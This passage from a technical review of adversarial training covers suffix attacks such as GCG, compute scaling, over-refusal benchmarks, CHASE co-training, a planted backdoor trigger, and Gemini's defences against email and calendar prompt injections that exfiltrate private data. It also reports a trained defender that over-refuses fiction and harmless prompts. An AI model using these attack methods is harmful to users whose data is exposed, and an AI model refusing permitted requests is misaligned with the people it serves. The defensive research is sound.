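The theorem describes only growth, so it doesn't mean that training on ten-token suffixes is enough against hundred-token ones. The bound is also very loose. In this setting, a model that always answered zero would have an error no more than a quarter of the lowest value the full bound can take, and no attacker could increase that error. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the trained model is usefully robust, and the case for training on short suffixes depends on the experiments.

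Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then tested them against suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. On every model, GCG's success rate rose with the square root of the test suffix length divided by the training suffix length, with a correlation above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success of suffix attacks by at least 30% at every test length. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, while training on 50-token suffixes took 18 to 20.

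These correlations are weak evidence for the square root itself. If longer test suffixes help the attacker and longer training suffixes help the defender, attack success will also tend to rise with M_test/M_train and many similar ratios. But models trained on short optimised suffixes did resist much longer ones, and this practical finding doesn't depend on the exact power.

The relation was less consistent for other suffix attacks. For BEAST, which builds its suffix one token at a time, the correlation was 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.26 on Llama-3-8B, which could be due to chance. For two other attacks there was little correlation, because training at almost any length brought their success close to zero.

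### From 64 steps to 128, and from the end to the beginning

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) varied the difference between training and test attacks more systematically. It used ten sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the models were classifiers, which covered six tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer. Qwen2.5 chat models were tested on a seventh task, refusing harmful requests, but only classifiers received adversarial training.

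The weakest of the three attacks, RandomToken, appends ten random tokens and tries again with new ones until the classifier makes a mistake or the budget runs out. GCG also appends ten tokens but optimises them separately for each input. BEAST appends 25 tokens and keeps the seven most promising suffixes as it goes.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 examples using the current model and added them to a growing pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, a mixture of clean ones and attacked ones from the pool, with recent and damaging attacks more likely to appear. Over R rounds, the number of GCG steps rose in a straight line from 8 to 64:

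steps in round r = 8 + 56 · r/R

Howe and colleagues strengthened the attack over the training rounds because an attack of fixed strength rarely succeeds in the later rounds, which leaves few useful examples. They did not compare this schedule with a constant one, so the results don't show whether starting with a weaker attack helped.

On several tasks, five rounds of training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The table shows how well the protection carried over to other attacks.

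| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Protection carried over at every model size |
| GCG | BEAST | Protection carried over at every model size |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG nine tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, small ones less |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No model size was reliably protected |
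| RandomToken | GCG | Small models gained some protection, large ones less |

Doubling the attacker's steps had little effect, but moving the same kind of string from the end of the text to the beginning defeated every model. Howe and colleagues ran the second test only once because it took so much computation, but the failure was clear at all sizes. The models had evidently learned something about strange text near the end of an input, and only the larger ones could apply it even a short distance away.

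The last row shows the reverse of the usual advantage of larger models. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models use crude rules to detect attacks, so seeing many random suffixes is enough to improve them. Larger models have little left to learn from random suffixes and need practice on optimised ones.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also asked whether attackers or defenders benefit more when both get more computation. For each trained model, they estimated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate and plotted it against the computation used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. Every slope was below 1, meaning that doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed.

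If the slope is 0.5 and the defender doubles its budget, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times its previous budget to keep the same success rate. If the attacker's budget also doubles, it has more than it needs, so its success rate rises. After ten doublings on each side, both budgets are 1,024 times their original size, but the attacker needs only 2^5, or 32, times its original budget to keep the same success rate, so it has 32 times as much as it needs.

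Larger models were harder to attack for a given amount of training, which shifts the whole line in the defender's favour. In the invented example, a larger model that made attacks take eight times as much computation would cancel the attacker's advantage after the first six doublings, which is 2^3, or eightfold. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage at every size they studied, but that large enough models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

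That forecast extrapolates a trend in classifiers well beyond the data. The comparison is also between the compute used for all of training and the compute used to attack a single input. A developer trains once, while an attacker who needs a new suffix for each input spends compute every time, so the defender could be better off in practice than the slope suggests. An attacker who finds one string that works on many inputs would not have that disadvantage. The slope was also worse for the defender when the test attack differed from the one used in training.

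### How much defence a larger model needs

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyses these data using a preregistered method and decision rule. The analysis covers eight Pythia model sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale holds the attacker at 128 GCG steps and asks how much computation the defender needs to reduce the attacker's success rate to 10% or lower without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. That computation includes the search for training attacks.

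On the spam task, all 16 training runs reached the target. The computation needed to reach it grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). Pretraining computation grows in proportion to N, because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text. The two middle rows of the table below are estimates from the fitted curve at round multiples of the smallest model's size.

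| Parameters | Defence computation, smallest model = 1 | Share of pretraining computation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 million | 1 | 0.3% |
| 76 million | 4 | 0.12% |
| 760 million | 16 | 0.05% |
| 2.6 billion | 33 | 0.03% |

This is a rise from roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The larger models needed far fewer training examples to reach the target, but each example took more computation. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, but the exponent for comparing word lengths was too uncertain for Canale to classify.

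The true exponent could be higher. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, so the small models were trained on weak attacks for much longer before strong ones were introduced. This probably inflated the compute they needed and made compute appear to grow more slowly with model size than it does. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but the exponent estimated from them alone could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

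Canale's most useful finding for choosing an attacker is that no model trained on random tokens reached the 10% target against GCG, at any size or on any of the four tasks. GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, so the training did help, but it was not enough even for models that went through as many as 250 rounds, with up to 2,048 random tries per attack.

In practice, random search would never find most of the suffixes that GCG finds, although both attacks may append any ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible suffixes of that length, and 2,048 tries cover almost none of them. Eight steps of GCG are also a weak attack, but they move towards the suffixes that 128 steps would find.

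### From optimised strings down to plain rewordings

If training against a strong attack also protected against weaker ones, that would favour training on the strongest attack. Training against GCG did protect against BEAST, which Howe and colleagues consider the weaker of the two. Reworded requests are a harder test because they take little computation to produce but don't resemble GCG's strings. In earlier work, a model trained with R2D2 resisted GCG but still complied with persuasive rewrites.

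One such result could mean that the training attack was too weak. Fu and colleagues' experiments help test this explanation because they increased the strength of the training attack and measured how often two attacks that use no suffix succeeded. PAIR rewrites a request repeatedly, and DeepInception sets it inside a fictional scene. The table gives success rates for two models by the length of the suffixes used in training.

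| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on meaningless strings also protected the models against readable attacks. Even training on strings of five tokens cut the success of PAIR, a readable attack, by more than a third on Vicuna and by more than two thirds on Qwen. Perhaps the models became more likely to refuse harmful requests, whatever text surrounded them.

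But stronger training attacks didn't add to the protection against PAIR. With 100 requests per test, the differences between training with 5-token and 50-token suffixes could easily be chance. A developer who saw PAIR succeed half the time on Vicuna and responded with longer suffixes would double the training time without improving protection against it. DeepInception's success on Vicuna, however, fell steadily to zero as the training suffixes grew to 20 tokens. DeepInception relies on a fixed template, so it can't respond to a refusal as PAIR does.

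Partial protection also appears in the opposite direction. AdvGame's attacker wrote only readable prompts, but training Qwen2.5-7B against it more than halved GCG's success rate. Models trained on one kind of attack therefore tend to gain some resistance to others, but this resistance can be much weaker than the developer needs.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Measurements of how much computation attacks need don't support ranking them on a single scale of strength. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) calculated the computation different attacks need to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Between the 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, it rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for an attack that picks from eight ready-made templates. Part of the rise for GCG comes from the larger model needing more computation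 for every query, but GCG's success rate after ten steps also fell further, from 99% to 73%, compared with 99% to 94% for the template attack.

Safety training can reduce one attack's success rate while raising another's. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given additional reinforcement learning for safety. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and GCG ran for just ten steps, which is very short for that attack. Still, it makes little sense to ask which model better resists a "stronger" attacker without specifying the attack.

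Attacks that differ in search effort mostly differ in degree. Examples include 64 versus 128 rounds of GCG, longer suffixes in the same place, and a different search for the same sort of suffix. Training on either the weaker or the stronger attack generally protects against the other, provided that the training attack already finds the kind of weakness a longer search would exploit. One-step image attacks and random tokens don't find that kind of weakness, although in theory they are just weaker searches of the same set of inputs. OpenAI successfully trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, which fits the same pattern because one capable attacker wrote both halves.

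Attacks differ in kind when they put the hostile text in different places or work in different ways. For a classifier, moving a string from the end to the start was enough to make it a different kind of attack. For a chatbot, the clearest example is the difference between optimised strings and rewritten requests.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports a similar division in models that score text, such as those that rank search results or grade a chatbot's answers. Success is easier to define for these models than for a chatbot, because an attack works if it raises the score of text that doesn't deserve it. The researchers trained models on typing errors, token swaps chosen with gradients, or changes to word vectors, each at several strengths. None of this training reliably protected the models against an attacker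 who simply inserted an irrelevant sentence or a copy of the search query.

Adding other kinds of attack to training worked better than making one attack stronger. Tamber and colleagues found that models trained on a combination of typing errors, token swaps, vector changes and inserted text could become more robust than models trained on just one of these, even against that one attack.

Hidden triggers are an extreme case. In a separate experiment, Canale planted a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models that made them produce a hostile phrase whenever a certain word appeared. The setup made removal harder, because training could counteract the part of the model that held the backdoor but not change it. Even so, when half of the safety training examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When none did, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples, at least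 16 times as many, in four of the five models.

A developer therefore can't make up for a missing kind of attack with a stronger version of one it already has. Within each kind, it needs an attack that searches well enough to find the weaknesses a determined attacker would use, but probably not the strongest one available.

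## What each choice costs ordinary users

A model trained to resist attacks may misclassify more ordinary photographs, refuse more harmless requests or write worse answers. Most of the methods researchers have tried on language models had at least one of these effects. Developers therefore need to know whether stronger training attacks make the damage worse, and whether the damage can be avoided altogether. Researchers first studied this with image classifiers, and proved that accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict on some kinds of data.

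### Why robustness can cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small mathematical example. A classifier has to guess a label y, either +1 or −1, from one reliable feature, which equals y 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, so it is mostly noise.

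With 10,000 weak features and η set to 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But their average is centered 0.03 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training makes the classifier rely on the weak features because together they predict the label more accurately than the reliable one.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can't reverse the reliable feature, which is +1 or −1. But the attack moves the average of the weak features to 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, so a classifier that uses the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

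No classifier can get the best of both. In 100 ordinary examples, the reliable feature will have the wrong sign in about five and conflict with the weak ones. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only one mistake, so it must side with the weak features in at least four of those five conflicts. By reversing the weak features, the attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95 examples. The classifier then sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time, and gets at most 19 examples right. In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

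pδ / (1 − p)

A model with 96% accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore have at most 76% accuracy under attack. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy is in the data itself.

How much ordinary users lose depends on how large a change the attacker may make. With a limit of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features keeps the right sign 97.7% of the time even under attack, more often than the reliable feature does. Training against that attacker therefore does not favor dropping the weak features.

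In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues also found that ordinary accuracy fell as attackers were allowed to make larger changes. But when there were few training examples, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the attacked images acted as extra data.

### One coefficient for the balance

TRADES, the method that Rice and colleagues compared with early stopping, lets a developer choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. In one, the classifier gets even the unaltered image wrong. In the other, it gets the unaltered image right, but an allowed change can push the image across the decision boundary. Training minimises

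E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the model's prediction for the unaltered image x, and x′ is an attacked version. The first term rewards the correct label. The second penalises the model when the attack changes its prediction, whatever the correct label is. The coefficient 1/λ sets how much the second term counts.

The table shows results for a small network on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step attack.

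| Coefficient 1/λ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The training attack is the same in every row, so these differences come only from its weight. As the coefficient rises, each point of robustness requires a larger loss of ordinary accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2, while going from 3 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.1 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 1.0. By Goodfellow's rule for weighing the two kinds of error, the first increase reduces total errors if attacks make up more than 19% of inputs, and the second only if they make up more than 68%.

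### Attacks that improved accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) that training on attacked images doesn't have to reduce ordinary accuracy. They suspected that earlier attempts had failed because of normalisation layers, which rescale a network's features using the mean and variance of the current batch. Attacked and unaltered images have different statistics, so the mean and variance of a mixed batch suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, gives attacked images their own normalisation layers and removes those layers after training. The rest of the network learns from both kinds of image.

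The best attack strength depended on network size. The table gives accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs for the smallest and largest networks compared.

| Pixel limit in training | Smallest network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.3% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 77.6% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 77.3% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 85.2% |

These differences are small, but as the attacks got stronger, the large network steadily improved by less than a point at a time, while the small network's gain shrank. At a limit of 4, the small network did worse than with no attacks. Xie and colleagues suggest that it lacked the capacity to learn from strong attacks. The largest network gained much more on a set of unusually difficult photographs, where its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

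AdvProp doesn't refute the argument from weak features. Its attacks were much smaller than the usual limit of 8, and its aim was accuracy, not resistance to attack. When the finished networks processed unaltered images through the layers meant for attacked ones, accuracy fell by 3.4 points in the smallest network and 1.9 in the largest. Handling attacks still lowered accuracy, but using separate layers for ordinary images avoided that loss. The method also takes much more computation than ordinary training, and according to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), it does far worse when that computation is reduced.

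Image researchers have since reduced the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness, but haven't eliminated it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifiers scored almost 100% on unaltered images. The paper's fitted curves predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computation a developer uses. People also scored about 90% on attacked images, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. Part of the remaining gap therefore reflects a flaw in the threat model, which counts the original label as correct even on images where it is now wrong.

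Other work suggests that training with full-strength attacks on every image lowers ordinary accuracy more than necessary. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training images where an attack a tenth of the usual size could already change the network's prediction. Weakening the attack on only those images improved ordinary accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, while weakening it on the others badly damaged robustness. Their full method raised both of a small network's scores by about a point, from 82.9% to 83.7% for ordinary accuracy and from 46.7% to 47.9% for accuracy under AutoAttack.

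Robey and colleagues proved that in a simple high-dimensional model, the conflict disappears if the classifier has to withstand most changes instead of all of them, though an attacker can search for the changes that still fool it.

Nobody seems to have proved a comparable limit for refusals by language models. A capable model can tell a question about killing a Python process from one about killing a person, even though both use the word "kill". If it refuses both, the likely cause is something it learned in training, which a developer may be able to correct.

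### How to measure over-refusal

The standard test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 harmless prompts, 25 of each of ten types, including words with a second, harmless meaning, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions with as few words changed as possible, so a model that answers everything can't pass.

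Even on this test, a low average refusal rate can hide a high rate on one type of prompt. The 2023 version of GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless prompts overall, but it refused 52% of those about fictional characters' private details.

Tests that use ordinary harmless prompts miss even more of these refusals. Suppose 1% of the requests a model receives are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and it refuses half of those and no others. It would refuse 0.5% of all requests, so a test with 100 random prompts would have a 61% chance of finding no refusals. But a crime novelist whose requests mostly fall within that 1% would be refused so often that the model would be hard to use.

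*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) collected borderline prompts. A language model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote them as harmless ones that might still be refused. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. A high refusal rate on the hard set is partly a result of this selection, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet refusals and is more useful for comparing models.

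Newer tests cover other situations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds multi-turn conversations in which the model has to use the context to see that a request is harmless. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a harmless prompt with a harmful one on the same theme, and *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that accept audio.

Researchers disagree about whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing hard harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful answers across 21 open models. Cui and colleagues counted only refusals of toxic prompts as safe, while Al Hasan and Biswas also counted harmless answers to them.

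By their measure, Qwen2.5-7B did well, refusing 0.8% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and giving harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. But the toxic prompts were plain requests, and when Paulus and colleagues attacked the same model with PAIR's jailbreaks, 45% succeeded. A model can therefore answer harmless prompts and refuse plainly toxic ones, yet still have little resistance to attack. Neither correlation shows what happens to one model as its training attacks get stronger.

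### CHASE

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a co-training experiment's results on harmless requests in unusual detail. In each cycle, an attacker trains against the current defender, and the defender then trains on the attacks that worked.

The attacker is a model with 14 billion parameters. Its instructions tell it to rewrite a harmful request and keep the intent, but not how to get past the defender. It receives no jailbreak templates or examples and has to learn by trial and error. It writes eight versions of each request, and each version earns

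bypass score × intent score

The bypass score is zero if the defender refuses. Otherwise it is the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. The intent score measures how well the answer serves the original request. The attacker's reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose a rewritten request gets a detailed answer to a different, harmless question, and scores 0.9 for bypass and 0.1 for intent. The reward is then 0.09. Averaging the scores would give 0.5 and encourage the attacker to change the subject.

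The defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trains in two stages. The reinforcement learning stage uses about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had succeeded as attacks. The reward is 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, with more for refusals that give a reason and redirect the user to something safe. After this stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. The algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt, so the defender learns little when the answers are all refusals or all compliant.

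In the supervised stage, the researchers sampled many answers from this half-trained model and kept its best refusals. When it produced none, another model wrote one. The defender then learned to imitate these refusals, along with helpful answers to ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset.

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender on five attacks it had not trained on. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully convincing and specific harmful answer. They also repeated the defender's training with attacks from PAIR instead of those from their own attacker. The scores in the table are averages over two sets of 100 harmful requests.

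| Test attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR's attacks | Trained on CHASE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP, which uses persuasion | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into rarer languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

Training on CHASE's attacks cut the mean score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on PAIR's. Training on PAIR worked much better against PAIR but helped little against anything else. Markasserithodi and colleagues credit their attacker's lack of templates, which they say forced it to find framings that many kinds of jailbreak share. The experiment supports training on a wider range of attacks, but it doesn't show whether the lack of templates caused the difference, because they did not train a similar attacker that started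 with templates.

The results for harmless use depend heavily on the test. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca prompts, but its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training data. The quality of its answers fell on MT-Bench, where its score dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. The largest losses were in mathematics, science and the humanities, and the losses in coding were much smaller.

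On XSTest, the defender answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts. The original model probably answered about 93%, since the figure Al Hasan and Biswas report for it seems to correspond to 17 refusals in 250. The drop was much larger for some types of prompt than for others.

| Type of harmless prompt | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Public figures' details | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
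| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Harmless targets, such as weeds | 28% |
| Figures of speech | 24% |
| Fictional characters' details | 16% |
| Games and fiction | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this drawback, the refusal of fiction and role-play, is also the method's strength. Most jailbreaks use one or the other, so refusing them blocks a common route of attack. This might suit a bank's customer-service assistant, but it would ruin a tool for writers. The refusals also extend well beyond fiction, as the defender refused most prompts like those asking how to kill weeds.

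The experiment doesn't show whether the stronger attacker caused the extra refusals, because the paper gives no harmless-use scores for the defender trained on PAIR. Two more cycles of CHASE lowered the mean harmfulness score to 0.162 and then 0.115, but the paper gives no harmless-use scores for those cycles either.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest remedy is to add harmless examples to the training data, but the kind of example matters. CHASE trained its defender on ordinary instructions, which rarely look like jailbreaks, so the defender could learn to refuse anything that does. WildJailbreak corrects this mistake by including harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. In Self-RedTeam, adding ordinary conversations instead restored the quality of everyday answers.

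A developer can also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, as AdvGame does, but the penalty protects behaviour only on prompts where training measures drift. CHASE gave the penalty a weight of 0.05, but its reinforcement learning stage used only harmful prompts, so that stage did not measure drift on harmless ones. Hu and colleagues did measure drift on ordinary conversations, but their Llama model still did worse on XSTest, presumably because ordinary conversations are seldom close to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests.

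CHASE also froze the original model's parameters and trained a small set of added ones. Markasserithodi and colleagues say this prevents the model from losing its abilities. But the added parameters affect every answer, and the fall in the MT-Bench score suggests that freezing the original ones is not enough to prevent that loss.

Developers can design the reward to favour useful work over refusal. In CHASE's reinforcement learning stage, a model that refused every prompt would still receive at least 0.55 each time. By contrast, GPT-Red's defenders had to finish the user's original task, so refusing everything would have brought them little reward. Rewarding task completion works well for prompt injections, where a legitimate task usually surrounds the attack. A plain jailbreak has no such task, so the developer has to add harmless requests and reward the model for answering them. The benefit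 of GPT-5.6's task reward is hard to judge without over-refusal figures for that model.

Finally, an attacker can try to provoke wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and *MAGIC* all train their attackers to make harmless requests look suspicious. The "max" in the training formula then covers both kinds of failure, so a stronger attacker no longer pushes the defender only towards refusal. This may be why *MAGIC*'s defender refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful when its attacker kept learning. The attacker has to be good at provoking wrongful refusals, though, and AdvGame's Llama attacker wasn't. Developers could also borrow the method Cui and colleagues describe for PHTest, which generates harmless prompts that a particular model is likely to refuse.

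### The choices side by side

For each training attacker, the table gives one measure of protection and one of harmless use. Paired figures are scores before and after training, unless otherwise noted.

| Training attacker | Method and model | Protection | Harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest, images | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, after training | Ordinary accuracy: 95.2% to 87.3% |
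| Strongest, optimised text | R2D2, Zephyr-7B | Requests broken by at least one attack: 100% to 77.5% | XSTest answered: 98.8% to 33.6% |
| Strongest, word vectors | Continuous, Zephyr-7B | Same test: 100% to 70.0% | XSTest answered: 98.8% to 50.8% |
| Strongest, rewrites and vectors | MixAT, Zephyr-7B | Same test: 100% to 15.0% | XSTest answered: 98.8% to 74.0% |
| Weak to strong, images | Friendly (limit 16) against plain adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under a 20-step attack: 45.8% plain, 49.9% friendly | Ordinary accuracy: 87.3% plain, 87.0% friendly |
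| Real users' tactics | WildJailbreak, Llama 2 7B | "Do Anything Now" success: 66.0% to 14.0% | Look-alikes answered: 99.2% to 98.4% |
| Natural prompts with a vector search | Distributional, Llama3-8B | Requests broken by at least one attack: 100% to 36% | XSTest score: 66.0% to 46.4% |
| Co-trained, one model | Self-RedTeam with ordinary examples, Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak success: 74.2% to 37.2% | Look-alikes answered: 99.2% to 96.9% |
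| Co-trained, two models | AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR success: 45.0% to 7.2% | Look-alikes answered: 100% to 94.4% |
| Co-trained in turns | CHASE, Llama-3.1-8B | Mean harmfulness: 0.479 to 0.272 | XSTest answered after training: 44.4% |
| Strong, trained in advance | GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 | Fake chain-of-thought success: about 95% on GPT-5.1, 4% on GPT-5.6 | No figures published |

Most rows can't be ranked because the studies used different models, attacks and judges. Even XSTest scores aren't comparable between studies, as the undefended Llama-3-8B showed. The protection column is probably the less comparable of the two. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same answers, the over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but the rates of harmful answers correlated at only 0.36.

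R2D2, continuous training and MixAT can be compared fairly because one team tested all three on the same Zephyr model. R2D2 gave the least protection and caused the most refusals, so refusing harmless requests often doesn't guarantee that a model is robust. But when the same team added GCG attacks to MixAT, the model became harder to break and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

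## Whether attackers adapt after training

A developer who trains on realistic attacks has to collect them before releasing the model. If those attacks stop working and people switch to others, the training data soon consists of attacks that few people still use. In security games, players acting as poachers adjusted within a few rounds, usually by repeating what had just worked. The case for realistic training therefore depends partly on how quickly real attackers respond to a defence.

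Static attacks can't measure how well a defence holds up against attackers who adapt, because they stay the same whatever the model does. Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that defences which had held against static attacks failed against adaptive ones. Researchers who built defences and tested them against both kinds of attack have found some of the reasons.

### Old and new attacks on Gemini

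*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind used its automated red-teaming system to train Gemini 2.5. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar event to make Gemini pass on private information, such as a passport number mentioned earlier in the conversation. The attacker can't see that conversation, so it needs a single text that works in many conversations.

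Three automated methods search for such texts: TAP, the actor-critic method and beam search. TAP and the actor-critic method write readable ones. In the actor-critic method, one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that each attack will work. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability.

To build the training set, the researchers gave a language model attacks from all three searches as examples, and it wrote thousands more in different styles and settings. For each attack that worked on the earlier model, they added a warning to the prompt and generated a new answer. They kept only answers that ignored the planted instruction and carried out the user's request. They trained Gemini 2.5 to imitate these answers, then continued adversarial training during reinforcement learning. The training set included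 attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar.

Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 2.5 with 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then reran the searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the share of new conversations in which the best text from each search succeeded.

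| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall across the six comparisons is 47 percentage points, but beam search accounts for about 60% of it. An attacker who can choose would use TAP, which still worked in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best text than it did against Gemini 2.0. The static test covered other tools and more kinds of private data, so the 18% isn't strictly comparable with these figures. Even so, Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only the static test.

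The 0% for beam search may also be too favourable, because an adaptive attack can fail by getting stuck. In an earlier experiment with eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks did worse than static ones in 8 of 24 comparisons. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search misleading feedback without removing the weakness, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers.

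They think Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly explains why readable attacks remained so effective. A model that follows instructions better may also follow planted instructions better. Panfilov and colleagues, however, found that more capable targets were harder to jailbreak.

In the calendar test, a simple warning reduced TAP's success more than adversarial training did. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information, in an instruction placed after the retrieved text, TAP's success rate fell to 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate was 6.2% against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. But the warning can also stop users from sharing their own information with people they trust, so it would be hard to use everywhere.

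### When the better defence becomes the worse one

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) found a case where defences ranked differently under adaptive attacks than under static tests. Developers therefore can't always rely on static tests to choose between defences, as they could if adaptive attacks raised every defence's failure rate by the same amount.

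They compared two methods that train on the same pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains an ordinary task, and the other contains the same task with an injection added. In output training, the model learns to answer the attacked prompt as it originally answered the clean one, reasoning included. Activation training doesn't use the answer. It works on the last few tokens before the reply begins, which are the same in both prompts, and minimises

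Σ ‖h(attacked) − h₀(clean)‖²

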